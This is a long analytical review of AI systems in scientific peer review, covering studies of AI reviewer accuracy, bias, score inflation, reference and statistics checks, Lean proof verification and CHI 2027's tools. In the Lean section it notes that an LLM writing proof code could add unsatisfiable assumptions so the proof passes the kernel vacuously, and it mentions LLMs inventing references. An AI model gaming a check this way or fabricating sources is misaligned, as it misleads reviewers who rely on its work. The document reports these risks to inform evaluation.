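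A fairer test is whether an AI reviewer agrees with a human as closely as another human would. Some AI reviewers pass this test, though two reviewers can agree for bad reasons. In *Just Ask the Model*, which covers 60 working papers in economics and social science, GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers matched a human evaluator's at least as closely as two humans' rankings matched each other. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a similar result for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a system calibrated on ICLR reviews.

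### Inflated scores

LLMs can also be too generous. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) gave nine open-weight models the full text of conference papers. The models' average ratings ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, roughly three to five points above the human averages. The models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had rated 3 or lower, but by only about one point or less on papers rated 7 or higher.

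A program that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would produce much the same pattern of errors, so these errors don't show that the models are better at recognising strong papers than weak ones.

Inflation is easy to correct if it affects all papers equally. A conference that accepts the top quarter of its submissions only needs to know their order, so it doesn't matter if every score is four points too high. A wrong order is much harder to fix. When Akella and colleagues gave five of the models only titles, keywords and abstracts, the best rank correlation with human scores was 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Giving them the full text did not help much.

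The models' ratings were more closely related to citations and other later measures of impact than to the human ratings. They may reflect something that the reviewers missed, but the models may well have encountered the papers and their reputations during training, since five-year citation counts exist only for older papers. Akella and colleagues also suspect that the models favour conventional work over research that changes a field's direction.

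Not all newer models rate papers so generously. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected ICLR papers the same median rating as human reviewers did, but rated the orals lower than humans did. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all three groups too highly. A conference that switched models between years would therefore have to recalibrate its threshold each time.

### Adding up points from a checklist

In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (July 2026), Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada found that an LLM's ratings moved further from human ones under strict scoring, where the score is calculated from the LLM's answers to narrower questions. This method seems attractive if an LLM's overall impression is unreliable, because AI reviewers are better on some dimensions than on others.

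They tested three open-weight models on 1,500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. To measure the distance between a model's scores *m*ᵢ and the average human scores *h*ᵢ for *n* papers, they used the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) Σ (*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² ]

The RMSE is 0 if the scores are identical, and large errors count for more than small ones.

In one condition, a model saw only the paper, and in another it also received the official NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro read 30 thorough human reviews and turn the reviewers' habits into a checklist. It listed traits of good papers, such as tackling a significant and timely problem, and of bad ones, such as making only an incremental contribution. A model either read the checklist and chose an overall score freely, or followed a strict rubric. Under the rubric, a paper gained a point for each good trait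 that applied and lost a point for each bad one, and the total, rescaled to between 1 and 10, was its score.

| Model | Paper only | NeurIPS guidelines | Checklist, free score | Checklist, strict rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 2.07 | 3.22 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.72 | 3.13 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.51 | 3.48 | 4.57 |

The rubric increased the error for every model. Checklists that Gemini drew from mediocre and poor reviews did the same, so the quality of the checklist was probably not the problem.

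One likely reason is that this kind of rubric weights every item equally. Suppose a paper tackles a timely problem, is well written and has extensive experiments, but its main theorem is false. It would gain three points and lose one, although any sensible reviewer would reject it. The rescaling could also be a cause. If the models tick most of the good items for most papers, the totals will bunch near the top of the scale, and the RMSE will rise even if the papers are in the right order. Li and colleagues measured only the distance between scores, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

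None of the conditions worked well enough for an AI to judge papers alone. A program that gave every paper a 5 would be within two points of the human average for any paper averaging between 3 and 7, a range that covers most conference submissions. Stronger models would presumably do better, but a conference should be wary of adding up separate scores for each dimension. Those scores could still help an area chair, who can decide that one flaw outweighs everything else.

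### Bias towards prestigious universities

Human reviewers tend to favour authors from famous universities, and LLMs may learn this bias from text that humans wrote. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM for this bias by adapting a method from hiring research, in which researchers send employers equivalent CVs under different names. Employers would notice if the same CV kept arriving, but an LLM with no memory of earlier requests can review the same paper thousands of times.

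The researchers removed the authors' names from ten recent articles in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, and attributed each article in turn to 40 invented authors whose names suggested different genders and ethnic backgrounds. Each invented author was listed at Harvard, at Stanford and at a less prestigious public university in each of those two states. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, assessed every combination 50 times in each of five tasks. As an editor, it scored the paper's quality and decided whether to reject it without review. As a reviewer, it scored the quality, wrote comments and recommended acceptance or rejection. Including versions with no author details, it produced 402,500 responses.

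The model was more lenient when given the author's identity. Its recommendations to reject, which made up 6.7% of the total, fell by 1.7 percentage points. Papers from the less prestigious universities received quality scores about 1.0% lower from the "editor" and 0.6% lower from the "reviewer". The gap in the "editor" scores appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

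The effect on rejections was less certain. A less prestigious university raised the reviewer's rejection rate by half a percentage point, which was barely significant (p = 0.045). Relative to men, women were recommended for rejection 1.6 percentage points more often at these universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this difference did remain significant after the correction. Otherwise, the effects of gender and race were tiny.

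A 1% penalty would rarely change a decision, but if one model judged every paper, it would always put the same authors at a disadvantage. The penalty could matter more for borderline papers than for the ten in this audit, all of which *PNAS* had published. The larger limitation is that Howell and colleagues tested one old model and had no human reviewers assess the same papers, so the audit can't show whether the model was more biased than people.

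An obvious remedy for this bias is to hide authors' names and affiliations. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at an economics journal in which hiding them from human reviewers reduced the acceptance rate of authors from top institutions. Human reviewers often guess who wrote a paper anyway, and an LLM can too, even when it sees only the text. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers until the researchers changed the titles and abstracts. Still, the audit is a better argument for hiding identities than for keeping human judges, who have a similar bias.

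### Two conditions for automation

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, go further than most critics and argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all. Their position paper, published at ICML 2026, sets two conditions for any automation of peer review:

1. **Diversity.** The system must preserve the variety of expert opinion that a panel of reviewers provides.
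2. **Resistance to gaming.** Authors must not be able to raise their scores easily without improving the science.

They consider both conditions necessary but not sufficient, and they argue that current systems fail both.

To measure diversity, they used a model that converts each review into a list of numbers, so that reviews with similar content and wording get similar lists. They calculated the similarity between pairs of reviews, where 1 is the highest value. For 60 papers from ICLR 2026, human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.88 for AI reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human ones, at 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, against 0.47 for humans. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

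The gap was much smaller among reviews submitted to ICLR. A detection tool classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. The flagged reviews had an average similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest.

This measure is rather crude because it mixes content with wording, and two reviewers can make quite different points in the same stock phrases. But Kim and colleagues' comparison of the criticisms themselves supports the same conclusion, so it is probably right. The conclusion counts against replacing a whole panel with AI reviewers, but not against adding one to a human panel.

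Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. They then looked at 8,015 ICLR papers that had received both human and AI-generated reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Area chairs saw both kinds of review, so this comparison is less circular than the one with posters and orals. However, ICLR papers had about four reviews each, most of them human, so the human average usually drew on more reviews and would be steadier for that reason alone. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked machine-written.

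A defender of AI reviewers could reply that humans are biased and inconsistent too. Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while AI reviewers trained on similar data tend to make the same errors. A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If *n* reviewers each have an error variance of *σ*², and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

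variance of the average score's error = *σ*² × [ (1 − *ρ*)/*n* + *ρ* ]

Averaging the scores of three reviewers cuts the error variance to a third of a single reviewer's if their errors are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), but only to two thirds if *ρ* = 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand reviewers could not bring it below half. The correlation of 0.49 between AI scores is not an estimate of *ρ*, because reviewers also agree when they are both right. But a conference that ran five models on every paper could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.

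Authors can manipulate current AI reviewers into giving higher scores. They have a strong motive to do so if the score determines whether their paper is accepted, but hardly any if they only want advice on a draft.

All this makes a good case against using AI as a standalone judge, but it doesn't show that AI systems should never write reviews. Baumann and colleagues narrow their position when they answer objections. They say they don't want to prohibit AI in peer review, but that it should not automate judgments relevant to acceptance until researchers have properly evaluated it.

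### AI reviews against paid experts

The strongest evidence on the other side is *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which appeared on October 22, 2026. King and Worthington note that earlier researchers had concluded at most that AI should supplement human reviewers. They had expected an AI reviewer to win some comparisons in some areas, but it won in every area by wide margins.

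Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit to a journal. Experts in the field choose reviewers from other universities, who are paid well, don't know who wrote the draft, and are told that good work may lead to more paid reviews. They must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half to two pages of constructive comments. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high, and former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

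The dataset includes every eligible paper from 2019 to 2026, which made 124 papers and 134 human reviews, as ten papers had two. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper at its maximum reasoning setting under two conditions:

- **Matched.** Claude received the anonymized paper and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, with no external tools.
- **Tuned.** Claude received a prompt written specifically for it and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average. The researchers wrote this prompt before any judging and never adjusted it to improve the results.

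Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that GPT-5.5 judged the reviews in pairs, so that no company's model graded its own work. It first decided which of seven areas, such as theory, methods, communication or sources, applied to each paper. Then it chose the better review overall and in each area, and rated both reviews from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

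GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, and its choice in the other two depended on the order of the reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each, without knowing which review was the AI's, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

An AI judge might favor AI writing, so King and Worthington ran several checks. They had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews still did better in both checks. They also did better when GPT-5.5 could read the full paper as well as the two reviews.

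Finally, they checked the reviews' claims against the papers. In the matched condition, they rated AI claims incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) and human claims incorrect in 152 of 956 (15.9%). The AI reviews had about a third of the human error rate and cited no fabricated sources.

### How convincing the comparison is

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds a success rate of almost 100% suspicious in itself. But a careful judge would prefer the AI review every time even if each were only slightly better than its human counterpart, because the success rate measures how often the AI review was better, not by how much.

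Erz also relays objections from critics who found in the appendix that almost all the papers were quantitative and that an LLM had come up with the areas for comparing reviews. The choice of areas can't explain why the AI reviews also won the overall comparison. The narrow range of papers is a fairer concern, and King and Worthington accept that more evidence is needed on whether the results apply outside rapidPeer and the social sciences.

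The most serious objection is that the former editors, who had not read the papers, may not have been experts on their topics. A non-specialist can see that a review is clear, detailed and polite, but not whether people in the field would care about its criticisms. In the study by Kim and colleagues, specialists complained most often that AI reviewers didn't know a subfield's norms, and King and Worthington's judges were badly placed to notice that weakness. There were also only thirty judgments. Even if all were independent, they would be compatible with a true preference for the AI anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

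The low error rate has a similar limitation. EconoTimes reports that a claim counted as incorrect only if the paper contained evidence against it, and that claims nobody could verify did not count as errors. This method would catch a reviewer who wrongly says a table is missing, but not one who demands an analysis that no specialist would think necessary. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues, whose scientists judged each criticism themselves, found that AI reviewers made more errors than the best human. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models they tested and may just be more accurate.

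Even with these doubts, the results are hard to dismiss. The human reviewers had better conditions than almost any journal provides, yet both the AI judge and the editors preferred the AI reviews by a large margin. The study suggests that for authors who want help with a draft, a current AI reviewer is at least as good as a paid expert, as well as far cheaper and faster.

### What the comparison leaves untested

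King and Worthington compared reviewers' advice rather than verdicts on whether to accept a paper. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard, but a standalone judge has to decide this. The study therefore can't show whether Claude or the human reviewers would have accepted the right papers.

None of the experiments so far has tested whether editors choose better papers with AI reviews than with human ones. Editors base their decisions largely on reviews, so more accurate and thorough reviews would plausibly help an editor who reads them critically. But the editor would still have to know which problems are serious enough for rejection.

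King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews. A review can look excellent without leading to a better paper, perhaps because the authors already knew about the problems or couldn't fix them.

They also didn't measure the collective effects of switching to AI. Each judge saw one pair of reviews at a time and couldn't tell whether Claude had made the same criticisms of dozens of other papers. Baumann and colleagues' evidence suggests that such repetition could be a problem if many journals relied on the same few models.

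Choosing the better of two reviews also doesn't measure what the worse one adds. Suppose the AI review makes eight good points and the human review makes four, two of which the AI missed. The AI review should win, but the author would be better off with both. Human reviewers can therefore be worth keeping even if AI reviews win nearly 100% of comparisons, as long as the humans' extra points are worth the effort.

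King and Worthington do not propose that an AI judge papers alone. In the arrangement Turner describes, a journal would publish an official review prompt. Authors would use it to revise their paper, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any disagreements. Most papers would have no human reviewer, but the editor would get a second AI review from a secret prompt, call in human reviewers for difficult cases and make the decision on every paper.

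### Two journals with opposite results

King and Worthington point out that two other comparisons from 2026, both using manuscripts submitted to medical journals, had conflicting results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were AI-written.

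The two studies may not contradict each other, because one examined the points that reviewers raised and the other asked editors to rate the reviews. An AI review can be clearer and better organised than a human one while covering fewer issues. Kim and colleagues found a similar split between the quality and number of GPT-5.2's criticisms. The two studies also used different models and journals, so neither settles which kind of review is better. The cardiology result supports King and Worthington's finding that editors like AI reviews, while the *BMJ Open* result is a reason to doubt that an AI review could replace several human ones.

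### Reasons for human judges that do not depend on quality

Even if an AI reviewer judged papers better than people do, there would still be arguments for leaving the decision to a person.

The simplest argument that an AI reviewer can't judge papers alone is in the title of Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* (2026). This is true by definition if a peer has to be a fellow researcher, but it only settles what to call the process. A journal could drop the word "peer" and still let an AI system decide.

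Accountability is a better reason not to let an AI judge papers alone. Turner accepts that AI reviews may be better for improving papers but argues that an accountable person should decide what to publish. In Turner's view, deciding whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal means judging what a field should read. If the decision is wrong or unfair, the authors need someone who can explain it and change it.

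One reply is that most human reviewers aren't accountable to authors either. They are usually anonymous, and an author who receives a careless review can complain only to the editor. So the argument supports keeping editors and area chairs much more than keeping reviewers, and King and Worthington's proposal would satisfy it. The argument also allows reviewers to rely heavily on AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* notes that the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft their reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable for the result.

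Another reply is that a person can be accountable in name only, by signing decisions on papers they have not read. To be accountable in practice, the editor must know enough about each paper to overrule the AI reviewer, and must sometimes do it. That takes time, which journals hope to save. As a reasonable compromise, editors might spend most of that time on borderline papers and appeals, where a human decision is most likely to change the outcome.

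Letting AI systems judge papers alone could also concentrate power. Baumann and colleagues point out that scientific communities use peer review to shape the direction of research, and worry about handing this role to AI systems. A few companies make the leading models, so a change in how one of them trains its model could affect which papers get published in many fields at once. King and Worthington are also concerned that a few providers could gain too much influence. Defenders of automation can answer that a small group of editors already has a lot of power, and that a journal could use several models and publish its prompts. But researchers can at least elect, persuade or replace their editors, and they have far less influence over AI companies.

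*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes dividing review between people and machines. Researchers would submit a short brief for humans, who would judge whether the research is worth pursuing, and a detailed appendix for machines to verify. A paper would have to pass both tests. Kostakos grants two objections, that "worthwhile" is too subjective a standard and that a model could choose a field's goals as rationally as people can, but denies that they count against the proposal. Kostakos argues that reviewers already present their tastes as judgments of soundness, and that stating the judgment of worth openly lets others contest it.

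That is a good answer to the worry about subjectivity, but it doesn't explain why people should choose the goals if a model could choose them equally well. The reason would have to be that researchers are entitled to set the direction of their own field, even if they sometimes choose badly. Many researchers probably believe this, but it gives them no reason to check every proof and reference themselves.

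## Checks that answer one question about a paper

Most reviewers would gladly hand off looking up references and recalculating statistics. A narrow check does one such task and leaves the reviews and the decision to people.

### What makes a task suitable

A suitable task starts with a definite question, meaning one that two competent people would answer the same way from the same evidence. An example is whether reference 14 exists. The question of whether the paper discusses enough earlier work is not definite, because experts can disagree about what counts as enough.

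The tool must also point to evidence that a person can inspect quickly. If it flags a mismatch between 412 patients in the abstract and 398 in a table, the reader only has to check those two places. A warning that the sampling may be flawed saves very little time, because the reader still has to study the whole methods section.

Finally, a check should have a harmless default for inconclusive results. Usually this means the venue does nothing and sends the paper to its reviewers as if it had never run the check. The reviewers are then no worse off, as long as they don't take the lack of a warning as proof that the paper is fine. If the venue instead counts inconclusive results against the authors, it penalizes them for every gap in the tool's database.

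Five kinds of check come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

| Question | What the tool compares | What it reports | Typical error | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the references exist and support the claims? | Reference list with databases; claims with the cited text | Entries without a match; unsupported claims | Flags a genuine but obscure work | A chair or the authors |
| Are the statistics consistent? | Reported results with recalculated ones | Numbers that can't all be right | Misreads an unusual test as a mistake | A reviewer or the authors |
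| Do the code and data match the text? | Methods section with scripts and data files | A sentence and a line of code that conflict | Overlooks a step in another file | Someone who reads code |
| Is the proof correct? | A formal version of the proof with the rules of logic | Acceptance, or the step that fails | Accepts a valid proof of a different statement | A specialist who reads the formal statement |
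| Is the reporting checklist complete? | The authors' answers with the paper | Answers that the paper doesn't back up | Treats a passing mention as compliance | The authors, then a chair |

### References

LLMs sometimes invent references that look real, and authors who write with them don't always notice. R&D World describes an analysis co-written by Maxim Topaz that found 2,564 papers with one or two fabricated references and 246 with three or more. These papers included 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews, which can influence medical guidelines. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the papers, and never because of the fake references.

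To find invented references, a tool splits the reference list into entries and searches for each one in bibliographic databases. It then compares the entry's authors, title and year with those of the closest match. An entry with no match is suspicious, but one with a single wrong author is harder to interpret, since it could be an LLM's invention or a typing error.

Tools vary widely in how well they detect fake references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports a comparison on 467 fake references from published papers and 2,889 genuine ones. GPT-5.2 caught about 78% of the fakes but also flagged 1,380 genuine references, so only about one in five of its warnings were correct. GPTZero, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 1,358. Gemini 3 Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed 116 fakes. CiteAudit, an open tool built for this task,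 caught every fake and wrongly rejected 100 genuine references.

Even CiteAudit rejected about 3.5% of genuine references, so a paper with 50 genuine references would get between one and two false alarms on average. A conference that acted on these warnings automatically would punish a large share of its honest authors.

Reiter (2026) explains in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several conferences on language technology, uses tools to find suspect papers and asks meta-reviewers to check them manually before rejecting any. A paper with an invented reference gets a desk rejection, meaning that the venue turns it away without a full review, and the authors' other submissions may be rejected too. Reiter supports the rule and calls fabricated citations completely unacceptable.

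In its statement on the subject, ACL defends desk rejection by arguing that a citation is a claim about how two works are related, and that a fabricated one compromises the whole document. Desk rejection seems right for a reference the authors never tried to look up. It is harsh when the entry is a garbled reference to a paper they did read, and a database search doesn't always show which case it is.

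EMNLP, another language technology conference, has a rule that is harder to defend. According to its partner GPTZero, EMNLP may desk-reject a paper with any *unverifiable* reference and may bar all its authors from submitting to the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Some genuine works are hard to verify, such as old theses and reports that are not online. The rule can therefore penalize authors for citing real work, so someone needs to make a serious effort to find the work before imposing a penalty. GPTZero flagged 90 of the 300 ICLR submissions it scanned, and checking that many papers would take a lot of searching.

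A reference can also be real but fail to support the claim attached to it. To check this, a tool has to retrieve the cited work, find the relevant passage and show it beside the claim. Suppose a paper cites a trial for the claim that a drug prevents strokes, but the trial found fewer strokes only among patients under 60. The mismatch is easy to see when the two passages are shown together. But if the tool can only open the abstract, it may wrongly report that a claim is unsupported when the support is in the full text. Deciding whether a loose paraphrase is misleading also takes some knowledge of the field, so this check is less definite than the first.

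### Statistics

Statistical results often include more numbers than they need, so a program can check them against one another. For a *t*-test, which compares two averages, researchers usually report the test statistic *t*, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the *p*-value. The first two determine the third. The program Statcheck finds such results in a paper, recalculates each *p*-value and flags any reported value that doesn't match.

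Averages can be checked in a similar way. If 28 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, their average must be a whole number divided by 28. An average of 3.45 would require the answers to add up to 96.6, which is impossible. The nearest possible averages round to 3.43 and 3.46, so the paper must contain a mistake, perhaps in the number of people who answered.

Neither calculation needs an LLM. An LLM can help find the numbers when authors report them in unusual formats, but it makes sense to leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program, which gives the same answer every time. False alarms typically come from misreading the test. A one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, gives half the usual *p*-value, and a tool that overlooks this will report an error where there is none.

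Some evidence suggests that journals benefit from such checks. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2023) lists a study that linked the use of Statcheck in peer review to a steep decline in reporting errors. This doesn't prove that the program caused the decline, since journals that adopt it may be getting stricter in other ways, but authors plausibly fix wrong numbers when an editor points them out. However, numbers can be consistent even if the experiment was bad or never took place.

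### Code and data

A tool can check whether a paper's methods section matches the code the authors ran. It lists the definite statements in the text, such as the number of repeated runs or the rule for excluding participants, and looks for the part of the code that carries out each one. It then reports any conflict, with the sentence and the line of code.

This suits LLMs well, and it is how GPT-5.2 found the conflicting formulas in the study by Kim and colleagues.

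The typical error is to look in the wrong place. Large projects spread their settings over many files, and a value in one can override a value in another. A tool that reads only the overridden value may report a conflict that never affected the results, or miss one that did. Running the code would settle many of these cases, but it can take weeks of computing time and needs data that authors can't always share. For most papers, a venue can realistically check only whether the code appears to do what the text describes, not whether it produces the reported results.

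### Flaw detection in TMLR and other published papers

Some tools search a paper for any objective mistake, which is a broader task than the other checks. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a GPT-5 tool that looks for problems such as factual inaccuracies and conflicts between claims and reported results, and suggests fixes. The tool ignores typos, as well as novelty, significance and clarity.

The researchers asked experts to verify 316 mistakes that the tool had reported in published papers. The experts confirmed about 263 of them, which puts the tool's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, at 83.2%. The researchers then ran the tool on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that prioritizes correctness over novelty. All the papers had already passed peer review, so reviewers had either missed the confirmed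 mistakes or let them stand.

A precision of 83.2% is good enough for advice but not for automatic penalties, since about one warning in six was wrong. It is also about the same as the share of correct criticisms that Kim and colleagues found in full AI reviews. The papers, models and experts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that restricting an LLM to objective errors doesn't by itself make it much more reliable. The advantage of the restriction is that people can tell whether each warning is right by looking at the paper.

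The experts' check doesn't measure the tool's sensitivity, the share of real flaws it catches. To measure that, researchers would need to know every mistake in a set of papers, perhaps by planting some themselves. Precision also doesn't show how much the mistakes mattered. A wrong index in a formula and a false main theorem each count as one confirmed error, but editors at a journal like TMLR would want to treat them very differently.

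### Proofs

A mathematical proof is the one part of a paper that a computer can check completely, but someone must first rewrite it in a formal language. Lean, the most popular such language among mathematicians, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones by the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof.

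Translating a paper into Lean used to take experts a great deal of work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own results, building on Lean's large library of verified mathematics. Authors can therefore run this check before submitting a paper to a journal.

OpenAI gave the largest demonstration so far on October 6, 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three the next day. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about formal mathematics. The three withdrawn manuscripts had a sign error and no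 Lean code. A tired referee can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof that depended on it.

A proof accepted by the kernel shows that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), points out that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might well have assumed it did.

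A formal statement can also look right but mean almost nothing. Suppose a paper proves that every network of a certain kind is stable, and the Lean version adds two technical assumptions that no network can satisfy together. The kernel will accept the proof, because any statement about all members of an empty group is true. An LLM generating code that has to pass could add such assumptions without anyone intending it. Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, though a bad translation seems a much more common danger than a faulty kernel.

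This still saves referees a lot of work. A specialist checking a 60-page proof can read just the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which might fill a page or two, and let the kernel check the rest.

Lean doesn't help an editor judge whether the theorem matters or whether the paper explains its ideas well enough for others to use them. A computer can verify thousands of true statements that no mathematician wants to know. A venue should be careful about requiring Lean code from everyone, because more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had none, and missing code doesn't suggest a mistake.

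### Checklists

Many venues ask authors to fill in a reporting checklist, with questions such as whether the paper states its limitations or gives the number of participants. A tool reads each answer, searches the paper for a passage that supports it, and reports any answer for which it finds none. The authors can then add the missing information or correct the answer.

How definite the question is depends on the checklist. A tool can easily check whether a paper gives a sample size, but not so easily whether a paragraph on limitations is honest. It may accept a sentence that merely mentions limitations, or flag missing details of a human experiment in a paper that contains only theorems. NeurIPS tried this kind of check in 2024 by offering authors an LLM assistant that compared their papers with their answers to its checklist. The comments went to the authors themselves, so they could ignore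 the unreasonable ones.

### One paper, three checks

Suppose a conference receives a paper about an app that reminds people to take their medicine. The authors randomly assigned 60 people to use the app or go without it. They report that people with the app missed fewer doses, with *t*(58) = 1.70 and *p* = .03, where 58 is the degrees of freedom. The conference runs three checks on the paper.

The statistics check recalculates the *p*-value as .09. A reviewer confirms this in a minute by entering the two numbers into an online calculator. A one-sided test would give about .047, so that can't explain the difference either. The authors admit that they copied the *p*-value from an older version of the analysis. The correct value is above .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the paper's main result is much weaker than it seemed.

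The reference check flags a 1983 report by a regional health authority because no database lists it. An area chair searches a library catalogue and finds the report after ten minutes. Under an automatic rule, this false alarm would have led to the paper's rejection.

The code check reads the main script correctly and reports no problems, but it misses a flaw in the analysis. According to the paper, a day without an entry counts as a missed dose, and the main script contains a line that does this. However, an earlier script had already deleted every day without an entry, so that line had no effect and the analysis left out many missed doses.

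The miss could do more harm than the false alarm, because nobody has a reason to investigate it. A reviewer who reads "the code matches the paper" may decide not to open the files. A better report would list the files and statements the tool compared, so the reviewer could see that the tool never examined the earlier script.

### The tools at CHI 2027

CHI, the human-computer interaction conference, planned four automated tools for its 2027 review process. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) promise that humans will make every consequential decision about a paper, but they concede that a "human in the loop" is not enough. A venue also has to specify what the tool produces, who sees the output, what they should do with it and what happens if they disagree.

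They argue for using the tools because people and software fail in different ways. They mention that GPTZero found apparently invented references in NeurIPS and ICLR papers that human reviewers had passed, and report seeing the same pattern when they tested their desk-rejection tool. This is a reason to use both, even if the software isn't the better reviewer.

The first tool checks whether a submission is complete. According to CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process*, it confirms that authors have named people with valid researcher IDs to review other papers in return, and that the paper has enough descriptors (keywords for its topic and methods). It then sends the authors a report, and they have a short time to fix any problems before screening begins. It does not assess the research. This narrow check is nearly ideal because its questions are definite and authors can correct both their own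 mistakes and the tool's.

The second tool compares a paper's descriptors with the expertise that reviewers have registered, and suggests three candidates to the associate chair, CHI's name for an area chair. CHI 2027's *Finding the right reviewers* (2026) says that good descriptors should also help identify reviewers who understand how a paper argues for its contribution. An ethnographer and an engineer might both study hospital software, for instance, but expect very different evidence. The associate chair has full authority over the choice and may look elsewhere. The tool's output is more a recommendation than a check, and its errors are harder to see because the associate chair may never learn about an excellent candidate it left out.

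The third tool flags papers for possible desk rejection. Associate chairs and the subcommunity chairs above them inspect the flagged papers and decide whether to reject them. Some of CHI's grounds for desk rejection are definite, such as using the wrong template, revealing the authors' names or leaving placeholder text in the paper. Others, such as being very sloppy, out of scope or detached from the literature on human-computer interaction, are less definite, and people from different research traditions may judge them differently. Flags based on the definite grounds therefore deserve much more trust than flags based on the others.

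The fourth tool is the most contentious, and by the test above it isn't a narrow check. It generates a report that assesses a paper's originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. According to CHI's description of its review process, associate chairs use this report in an "assisted desk reject" phase, which removes papers without a realistic path to acceptance. If the report suggests rejection, the associate chair reads it together with the paper and forms a judgment. A subcommunity chair and a papers chair must confirm any rejection, and the associate chair gives the authors written feedback. The report's ratings aren't used in the final decision on papers that go to full review.

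Researchers objected to this phase in late August 2026. Crichton (2026) wrote that associate chairs would read AI-generated summaries to desk-reject 40–50% of submissions. Echtler (2026) asked CHI to publish the rubric or prompt and name the model. Two days later, Cox and colleagues listed the rubric report in their post as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review", which conflicts with CHI's description of the process.

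The objectors had a point, even though people read the papers under CHI's procedure. With around 15 papers each, associate chairs might look hardest for faults in the ones the report had marked as weak. Asking them to write down their own judgment before opening the report would reduce this risk. Publishing the rubric would also help, because authors can't challenge an assessment without knowing what it measured.

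### Feedback before submission

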